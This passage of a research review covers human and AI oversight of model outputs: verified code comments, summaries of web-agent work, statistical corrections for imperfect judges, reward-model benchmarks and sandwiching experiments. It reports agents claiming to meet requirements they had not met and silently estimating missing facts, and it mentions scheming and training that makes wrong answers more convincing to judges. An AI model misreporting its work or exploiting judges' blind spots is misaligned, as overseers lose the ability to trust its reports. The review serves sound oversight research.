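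The proof applies only to a smaller version of the program, because the AI first limits every loop to five repetitions to keep the work manageable. A sorting program that should handle 100 numbers could therefore pass and still fail on a long list.

A verified fact can also be weaker than it seems. In the paper's example of a sorting program, a counter is supposed to equal the number of swaps. The assertion for this property compares the counter with a second variable, immediately after the program has copied that variable into the counter. The assertion would therefore hold even if the program had counted the swaps wrongly.

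In one study, crowdworkers with jobs in information technology gave 400 answers to ten multiple-choice questions about programs. Those who saw verified comments on the code were right more often on eight of the ten questions, and on one question accuracy rose from 40% to 100%. But each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments, so workers could find the answer by reading it. The study shows that people can use verified comments to understand a program. The workers didn't have to find a bug or decide whether to accept the code.

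### A clearer view of an agent's work

Agents that browse the web for a user often leave a long record of what they did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies on how best to present this record, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent estimated the price for young people because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

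The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the gap may not be due to the summaries. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

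For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the evidence in the record. Each person judged four results with this interface and four with the usual display:

| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Verdicts that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
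| Average confidence when approving a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages and averages. By these counts, accuracy rose slightly only because people no longer rejected two correct results. The false approval rate was 46% with both displays, and people who approved a wrong result were more confident with the new display.

The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. Independently checking each requirement might have had a different effect, but the study didn't test this.

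### Dividing the work between people and AI

Another approach is to give people only the questions an AI is likely to get wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. More than 420 non-experts answered the same questions.

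The researchers first calibrated the AI's confidence, because a model that reports 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. On 40% of the questions, they compared stated confidence with actual accuracy and fitted a curve to convert one into the other. They used the same questions to choose a threshold for each type of task. The simplest rule was then:

- use the AI's answer if its calibrated confidence is at or above the threshold;
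- otherwise, use the majority answer from the people.

Other versions also used people's confidence. On the remaining 952 questions, people alone got 49.9% right and the AI alone got 68.9%. The best combination of the two got 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone, which could easily be chance.

Perfect routing would have gained much more, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but those questions were hard to identify. Asking people when the AI is unsure helps only if they are more accurate than the AI on those questions. On 122 questions where the AI's confidence was especially low, the AI got 37.7% right and people got 28.4%. Low AI confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

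Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy on those 122 questions to 38.3%, less than one question better than the AI alone. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the AI had been right, but by only 5.3 points where it had been wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

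Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This helped with long documents and factual searches, but not with spotting deception. For some conversations in which an AI might have been deceptive, the parts covered the topic, such as gardening, but did not cover whether that AI's behaviour was suspicious. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's errors.

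### Why some aids work

The more successful aids rely on evidence independent of the answer and its author. The security labels came from a model trained on experts' judgements, and the coding judges improved because a tool ran the programs. In the agent study, by contrast, the ticks repeated what the agent had reported about itself.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a judge follows an aid's verdict in a share f of cases and relies on their own judgement in the rest. If they follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

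J with the aid = f × J of the aid + (1 − f) × J of the judge alone

A reader whose own J for security is 0.1 can raise it to 0.59 by following a warning system with a J of 0.8 70% of the time. An explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong answers has a J of 0. A judge who starts at 0.46 and follows such an explanation 30% of the time falls to 0.32, and may also feel more confident.

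People can do better than this model if they can tell when the aid is wrong. That is easier if a critic supplies an input that makes the program fail instead of only claiming there is a bug.

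## How can checkable answers measure and correct a judge's errors?

Researchers can use checked answers to estimate a judge's error rates, then use those rates and the judge's approvals to calculate how many unchecked answers are correct. This works well when the judge is good, but a poor judge's verdicts add almost nothing to what the checked answers already show. Researchers can also use checked answers to identify which raters deserve more weight and which reward models score working code higher than broken code.

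### From approval back to correctness

Let θ be the share of answers that are correct, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 the judge's specificity. In these symbols, the approval rate p is

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the invented judge with a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.5 and an approval rate of 68%, it gives

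θ = (0.68 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.3 = 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6

This recovers the true share of 60%. For the worse batch, the formula corrects the judge's 59% approval to 30%.

Raw approval can also be too low. This judge rejects a fifth of the correct answers, and when very few answers in a batch are wrong, those rejections outnumber the false approvals. The two errors cancel out when about 71% of the answers are correct. Raw approval is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the point, (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1).

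The formula can give impossible results. Over many answers, this judge should approve between 50% (if all are wrong) and 80% (if all are correct). If it approves 45% of a batch, the formula puts the share of correct answers at −17%. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but in a large batch a negative estimate suggests that the judge's error rates don't apply to these answers.

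### Why a weak judge can't be corrected

Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, and chance affects the estimates. If there are n unchecked answers, and the calibration set has m1 correct and m0 wrong ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

The three terms in the square brackets come from chance errors in the approval rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Collecting more verdicts on unchecked answers shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so halving J roughly quadruples the variance.

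Suppose the hypothetical judge has given verdicts on 1,000 unchecked answers, and the calibration set has 120 correct and 80 wrong answers. The corrected figure is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 23 points. Its standard error is about 12 points, which is larger than the eight-point error in raw approval. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists found the same problem with disease tests, where a corrected estimate can be further from the truth on average than an uncorrected one.

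When J is 0, the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. The accept mark in the Java security sample had a J of only 0.007, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate would change the corrected figure by more than 140 points. The true J could even have been negative, in which case the correction would go in the wrong direction.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and adds it to the approval rate:

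θ = approval rate on unchecked answers + (share correct − approval rate) in the calibration set

If 60% of the calibration answers are correct and the judge approves 68% of them, its approval rate overstates correctness by 8 percentage points. If the judge also approves 68% of the unchecked answers, subtracting those 8 points gives an estimate that 60% of them are correct.

A weak judge's verdicts still add a lot of noise to this estimate. The weighted version, PPI++, starts from the checked answers and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

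θ = share correct in the calibration set + λ × (approval rate on unchecked answers − approval rate in the calibration set)

By chance, the calibration set may contain a larger share of correct answers than the batch it came from. The judge will then tend to approve a larger share of the calibration set than of the other answers, so the estimate can be corrected by subtracting some of that difference. The weight λ sets how much to subtract. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, while at 0 the judge's approvals have no effect. For the invented judge, with 200 checked and 1,000 unchecked answers, the best weight is about 0.28. If 61% of the calibration answers were correct, and the judge approved 70% of them but 68% of the rest, the estimate would be 61 − 0.28 × 2, or 60.4%.

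Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all three methods. The table applies them to a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, a batch that is 60% correct, 200 randomly chosen checked answers and 1,000 unchecked ones:

| Judge's J | Margin of error, Rogan–Gladen | Margin of error, PPI | Margin of error, weighted PPI |
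|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.5 points | 5.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 | 13.5 points | 7.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.3 | 24.3 points | 8.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 0.1 | 75.6 points | 9.7 points | 6.8 points |

Ignoring the judge and counting the correct answers among the 200 gives a margin of 6.8 points. Weighted PPI is never worse than this if the weight is right, but with a weak judge it is hardly better. The other two methods do worse than the count unless the judge is good.

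The gain from weighted PPI depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. With unlimited unchecked answers, m checked answers are as informative as m / (1 − ρ²) checked answers would be without the judge. For the invented judge, ρ² is about 0.1, so 100 checked answers are equivalent to about 111. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At those thresholds, 100 checked answers are equivalent to about 167 and 125, respectively. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels.

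### When the new answers differ from the checked ones

PPI needs a calibration set that resembles the unchecked answers, ideally a random sample of them. Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same, so it can cope with a batch that has more wrong answers. Suppose the calibration set is 60% correct, and the invented judge then sees a new batch in which only 30% of the answers are correct:

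| Method | Estimate if the new batch is 60% correct | Estimate if the new batch is 30% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval | 68% | 59% |
| Checked answers alone | 60% | 60% |
| PPI | 60% | 51% |
| Weighted PPI (λ = 0.28) | 60% | 57% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | 30% |

The methods that looked best in the previous table do badly here. Weighted PPI relies mostly on the checked answers because they were a better guide than the judge, and it still does so when they no longer represent the batch. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer weighted PPI for its precision. Both recommendations are sound under their own assumptions. Weighted PPI is the better choice for a researcher who can check a random sample of the current batch. For one who has only an old calibration set, Rogan–Gladen is safer if J is high and there is good reason to think the error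 rates haven't changed.

### How many labels it takes

Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points in total width for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their example is an easy case because the judge approves 30% of the answers, as it would if every answer were wrong, so the estimated share correct is zero and the interval can't extend below that. By the variance formula above, a batch that was 60% correct would need about 560 labels to reach the same width, even with unlimited unchecked answers.

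Researchers can label more efficiently by choosing how many correct and wrong answers to include. If the judge approves most answers, its sensitivity affects the result more, so they should check more correct answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind to see which error rate needs more data.

They also calculate when Rogan–Gladen beats using the same labels directly on the new batch. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J has to be above about 0.71, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

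Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. Two AI judges predicted the votes with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as the calibration set, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with weighted PPI. Applying the usual formula to the calibration votes alone, about 45 per pair, would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the AI judges didn't make the estimate more precise.

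Raw scores can look more reliable than they are because their margins of error are small. In some of Chen and colleagues' tests, the interval around the raw score missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. High agreement with people doesn't prevent false findings either. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

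These papers study AI judges and treat human labels as the truth. When the labels are Arena votes, the correction estimates what people would have preferred, which may not be the correct answer. But the formulas work for any judge and any set of labels. If people are the judges and tests provide the labels, the formulas estimate how many of the programs that people approved or rejected would pass the tests.

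### Weighting raters with hidden questions

Companies that pay people to rate answers often mix in questions whose answers they already know, without telling the raters which ones. The results show how often each rater accepts correct answers (sensitivity) and rejects wrong ones (specificity). A company can then drop the worst raters or weight each verdict according to these rates.

If raters make their errors independently, each approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by q1 / (1 − q0), and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − q1) / q0. These factors are 1.6 and 0.4 for the invented judge, and 9 and one ninth for a careful rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Suppose an answer starts with even odds, two raters like the invented judge approve it, and the careful rater rejects it. The odds are then 1.6 × 1.6 / 9, or 0.28, so the answer has a 22% chance of being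 correct, even though a majority vote would accept it. At least five approvals from raters like the invented judge would be needed to outweigh the careful rater's rejection.

A rater whose J is 0 has factors of 1 and no influence. If J is negative, the rater's approval lowers the odds that an answer is correct, and their disapproval raises them. The accuracy of these weights depends on the estimates behind them, and hidden questions use up paid time. With 20 wrong answers among the hidden questions, a rater whose true specificity is 0.5 could easily score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

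The statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate error rates without any known answers. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is correct, as in the example above.
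4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

The model gives more weight to raters who often agree with the weighted consensus and less to careless ones. It works well when most raters are better than chance and their errors are independent, but it can fail badly when most share a blind spot. Suppose three of five raters approve any code that runs, while the other two also check whether it is secure. Insecure code that runs is then approved by three votes to two, and the model scores the two careful raters as too strict. Adding some snippets with known security flaws can correct this, because they reveal that the other three raters miss such flaws.

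### Reward models against an answer key

The same approach can test reward models. For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick and colleagues took checkable questions from five existing test sets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following instructions. They generally dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Each question has 32 answers from a single language model (one of four), so the answers differ less in style than answers from different models would.

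The table shows how often various judges picked the correct answer from a pair, and how often they predicted people's votes on Chatbot Arena's coding questions:

| Judge | Correct answer, mathematics | Correct answer, code | Human vote, coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 54% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% | 67% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% | 64% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% | 60% |
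| Always pick the longer answer | 50% | 31% | 61% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model that the researchers used as a judge, was the best at predicting votes on code and among the best at mathematics, but it was barely better than chance at recognising working code. The models had seen a few example tests with each programming task, and the answer key used a larger set, so many wrong programs probably failed only on unusual inputs. Picking the longer answer, shown in the last row, predicted 61% of the votes but found the correct program only 31% of the time.

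The two coding columns use different questions and answers, so the comparison is rough. Claude's accuracy on mathematics fell from 86% to 63% with a different prompt, so a judge's measured error rates apply only to the prompt used to measure them.

Having 32 answers per question also allows a test closer to how developers use reward models, in which the model scores several answers and selects the one with the highest score. More answers raise the chance that one is correct, but also the chance that one scores highly because of a weakness in the reward model. For answers from GPT-4o-mini, a rule that always picked the longest peaked at 55% accuracy with fewer answers and fell to 43% with all 32.

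### From test scores to votes

Frick and colleagues tested whether these scores predict the results of training. They used nine reward models to train separate copies of the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained each copy directly on pairs of answers to prefer the top answer over a lower-ranked one. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three that had not been trained this way, and collected 12,190 votes.

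Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the model's rating from 1,178 to 1,216, enough to win about 55% of votes against the untrained model. Training with four of the nine reward models led to ratings slightly below the untrained model's, though within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences predicted these ratings better than its accuracy on correctness. Their published scores give correlations of about 0.71 for preferences and 0.60 for correctness, but with nine reward models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on mathematics alone had a correlation of about 0.75, higher than overall accuracy on preferences. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the preference scores predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness scores predicted them as well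 as before.

It would be natural for accuracy on votes to predict the final result better, since that result was also measured by votes. A developer who wants to win votes has some reason to choose a reward model by that accuracy. But nobody checked how many of the nine models' answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show which reward model is best for a developer who wants working code. The table suggests that accuracy on votes could be a bad guide for that purpose, because Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the best of the reward models at recognising working code but among the worst at predicting votes.

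### Later benchmarks

Later benchmarks test correctness and style separately or compare accuracy with other outcomes. RM-Bench, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses to study bias, presents each correct and wrong answer in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with formatting. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that rewards length and formatting will perform badly.

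PPE is still hard for small reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 63.8% accuracy on PPE's correctness questions for a new eight-billion-parameter model. The best model of that size in the original PPE paper scored 64%. The new result concerns one experimental design, so it doesn't show how well the strongest AI judges would do now.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' accuracy mainly with checkable results instead of votes. On most of their questions, a reward model has to find the one good answer among four. They tested 113 reward models, then had each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other test sets, most of which have answer keys. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87. So when the goal is mostly correctness and the reward model only has to select an answer, accuracy against a key is a good guide to how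 well it will do.

Benchmark score was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, and those that scored anywhere from 50% to 69% on the benchmark gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training.

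*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in an experiment with artificial preferences. The researchers built ten reward models from data with different shares of reversed labels, and treated each in turn as the truth. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of picking the best answer and at 0.64 with the results of training. Models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Testing with more answers per question improved the predictions, even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

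An accuracy score counts all of a judge's errors equally, but some matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a simplified mathematical model, that a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never writes has a negligible effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. If a language model often writes programs that pass half the tests and rarely writes fully correct ones, rewarding the half-right programs can keep it writing them for a long time.

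Errors in a checker can also harm the model being trained. *VerifyBench* (2025) describes training a small model on mathematics problems, with various AI models checking its answers against a reference solution. The model improved significantly with accurate checkers, but weak ones could leave it worse than before training.

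## Does a correction learned on checkable answers hold where no check exists?

A correction learned on checked answers is valid for unchecked ones only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. These rates often change with the subject, the model that wrote the answers and how that model was trained. If the correction uses the wrong rates, the corrected result can be further from the truth than raw approval.

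The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when a batch has more wrong answers, but the proof by Lee and colleagues assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, which is never strictly true. Specificity is an average over all the kinds of wrong answer in the calibration set, from programs that crash at once to programs that accept forged certificates, so it changes when the mix does. The developers who scored 85% on correctness and 60% on security would need a separate correction for each. The practical question is how far the rates move and how much damage this does.

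### One judge, two models, four subjects

Fiedler measured this with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Larger AI models then judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing which option the small model had chosen.

Fiedler took the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct the results for both models. Somebody who had paid for labels on an old model and wanted a cheap comparison with a new one might do the same. The table shows how far Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen, in percentage points, when the judge was a model called Mistral Large:

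| Subject | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True lead | Lead by raw approval | Lead after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. A shared correction can't repair a comparison that points the wrong way. When both models use the same error rates, the specificity cancels out and leaves

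corrected lead = lead by raw approval / J

Dividing by 0.38 turns a deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33. Fiedler concludes that correction is necessary but not sufficient. The figures support a harsher conclusion about shared corrections, because raw approval was closer to the truth than the corrected scores in all four subjects, with both judges.

Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The second judge also approved 75% of Gemma 3's, which suggests the cause was how Gemma 3 wrote its answers and not a quirk of one judge. Fiedler had told the judges to approve only reasoning sufficient to reach the answer, so Gemma 3 may have left out steps.

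A correction can also fail when the model stays the same and the subject changes. Suppose Gemma 3 and Qwen each got 75% of a batch of biology questions right, and someone corrected Mistral Large's verdicts with the error rates measured on mathematics. The corrected estimates would be 58% for Gemma 3 and 89% for Qwen. One estimate is too low and the other too high, so no single adjustment for biology being harder to judge would fix both.

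As a diagnostic, Fiedler proposes measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the difference was −0.29, and the interval (−0.46 to −0.13) clearly excluded zero, which is strong evidence against sharing a correction. In mathematics it was −0.12, and the interval just included zero (−0.25 to 0.02). Sharing might have seemed defensible there, but with the shared correction Gemma 3 still came out significantly worse when the two models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference as a reason not to share a correction, but doesn't treat a small one as sufficient reason to share. Measuring the difference also requires labels for both models, so sharing then avoids much less labeling.

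A correction can fail even when J is identical. If the invented judge from earlier became more lenient, its sensitivity might rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and its specificity fall from 0.5 to 0.4. J would still be 0.3. But in a batch that was 60% correct, approval would be 78%, and the old correction would give an estimate of 93% correct. Researchers should compare both error rates, not just J.

Checking some answers from each model worked better. With weighted PPI and separate labels for the two models, the estimated lead in mathematics was −0.9 points, close to the true lead. In biology it was +14.9 points, with the right sign but about three times too large.

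### After another round of training

The judge, the subject and the model's name can all stay the same while further training changes the model's errors. Suppose training leaves 60% of a model's answers correct, as before, but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that the invented judge's specificity falls from 0.5 to 0.35:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% |
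| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Approval | 68% | 74% |
| Estimate with the old error rates | 60% | 80% |
| Estimate with new error rates | 60% | 60% |

After training, raw approval is 14 points too high and the estimate from the old correction is 20 points too high. The developer sees approval rise six points, divides that by the old J of 0.3, and reports a 20-point improvement that did not happen. A fall in specificity of this size is realistic, since the students' specificity in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment fell 18 points after the model was trained.

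Better judges give some protection. If both rates had started at 0.9 and specificity had fallen by the same 15 points, the old correction would give an estimate of 67.5%.

Judges' error rates can also change over time. The programmers who worked with a coding agent caught silent defects almost twice as often in the second round as in the first, so error rates measured in the first round would have been out of date by the second.

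Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that reduced failures such as deception in other models. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that it didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### What gets into the answer key

An answer key contains only answers that somebody could check, and these often differ from answers nobody could check. For example, a programmer can write a test for "sort this list" because the request is precise enough to imply an expected output, unlike "make this easier to maintain".

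*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same problem in safety research. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI divide a hard task into smaller ones that people can judge. Some of these are easy to check, but others still need judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want). Experts may still disagree about that, although dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often a reviewer is wrong about whether the experiment's code runs is weak evidence of how often they are wrong about its relevance.

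Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct answers, whether testable or not, and rejects 80% of wrong answers that tests can catch but only 40% of those they can't. If the calibration set contains only testable answers, the corrected estimate for a batch of untestable answers will be 87% correct when the true share is 60%.

Researchers can extend an answer key by planting errors, but they usually have to plant obvious ones. For *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with AI scores. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. They excluded cases where the experts' consensus was unclear or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Without these exclusions, nobody could say which score was wrong, but they also mean that the detection rate describes the clearest cases,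 and experts probably do worse on the ones left out.

Many answers that seem uncheckable can be checked with enough time and money. The review of C++ answers was slow, but it produced labels. A researcher with a limited budget can pay for careful reviews of a random sample of these hard-to-check answers and estimate the judge's error rates from that sample, rather than from answers that are easy to check. The researcher can also measure error rates separately for each type of answer and reweight them to match the new batch, provided that every type appears in the calibration set. Neither method helps with questions that no procedure can settle.

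### Sandwiching

Researchers can test whether people can supervise an AI on questions they can't check by using questions that experts can check. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed such an experiment, now called sandwiching. The model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. Cotra's example was medical advice, where a model has read far more than a layperson but may repeat bad advice from the internet.

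Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should have no part in the training, because otherwise their knowledge would leak into the method being tested. Another commenter doubted that the problem is solvable. The commenter argued that business owners who know nothing about law have always had to rely on lawyers to write their contracts, and that centuries of practice haven't produced a good way to make those contracts as good as the ones an owner with legal expertise would get.

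Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They replaced the experts with an answer key and let participants question a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One task used exam questions from MMLU, the older version of the test that Fiedler used. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The time limit made them non-experts, since anyone who had read the whole story could have answered.

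| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did much better than either people alone or the assistant alone. Participants learned to trust it on single facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and to restart the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. The result is encouraging, but only four people's answers counted on each task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone to count as a non-expert.

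Seeing the correct answer after each question made the experiment easier than real oversight, because participants could find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Their accuracy rose only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves, so they learned little from this that they could reuse. But they never had to decide, without an answer key, whether their method had become reliable enough to trust. They might have decided badly, because on the exam questions where the group's combined confidence was 99%, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time.

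The benefit may also depend on the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) contrasts Bowman and colleagues' result with other research on teams of people and AI, which found that the gains vary greatly by task. For example, the non-experts who answered questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about added almost nothing to the AI's score.

A recent successor, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), moves from judging answers to specifying software. An AI system asked users simple multiple-choice or ranking questions about a website they wanted, then wrote a detailed list of requirements. The score was the share of requirements in a hidden target document that the list met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method scored 0.55, compared with 0.36 for ordinary conversation, an improvement of 54%. But the same model scored 0.46 without asking the user anything, so the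 gain over the better alternative was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that gain was only about 4%.

Most of the users in Zhou and colleagues' tests were simulated. One AI model played the non-expert, with access to the target document, and another did the scoring. The experiment shows that good questions can draw out what a user already knows, but it provides less evidence about whether users can recognise a fault in something they don't understand.

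Neither experiment applied error rates learned on one set of tasks to another, so neither tests the correction directly. Results from production use could show whether laboratory error rates hold up, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using methods in production to supervise more capable models.

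### Research proposals without a key

When no answer key exists, researchers often use agreement among experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for proposals in AI safety research, where an idea's value may depend on how future AI systems behave. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

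At first, researchers from the two pairs agreed on which of two proposals for the same prompt was better 53% of the time, about what chance would give. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences a researcher was strongly confident in.

Most of that gain came from selection. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, and agreement across all 353 was 49%, slightly lower than before. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid, but it didn't increase agreement overall. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, also drew on proposals from different prompts, and ended up with 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The benchmark therefore covers the proposals that are easiest to rank, and a model that did well on it could still be useless for ranking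 proposals with closer scores.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is only just better than guessing. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On those 18 pairs, the models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the prompt better, although they, like the human researchers, had been told not to focus on this.

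The 77% measures approval by experts, not correctness. If the researchers share a mistaken belief about which methods will work, a model that correctly disagrees with them loses points. They also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, plus another hour for discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

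*TASTE* also offers some evidence on whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement elsewhere. AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but their agreement with experts about research was near chance. If skill at checkable tasks carried over easily, they should have scored higher. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways. A direct test would train copies of one model with and without the checkable tasks, then compare their judgement on other questions.

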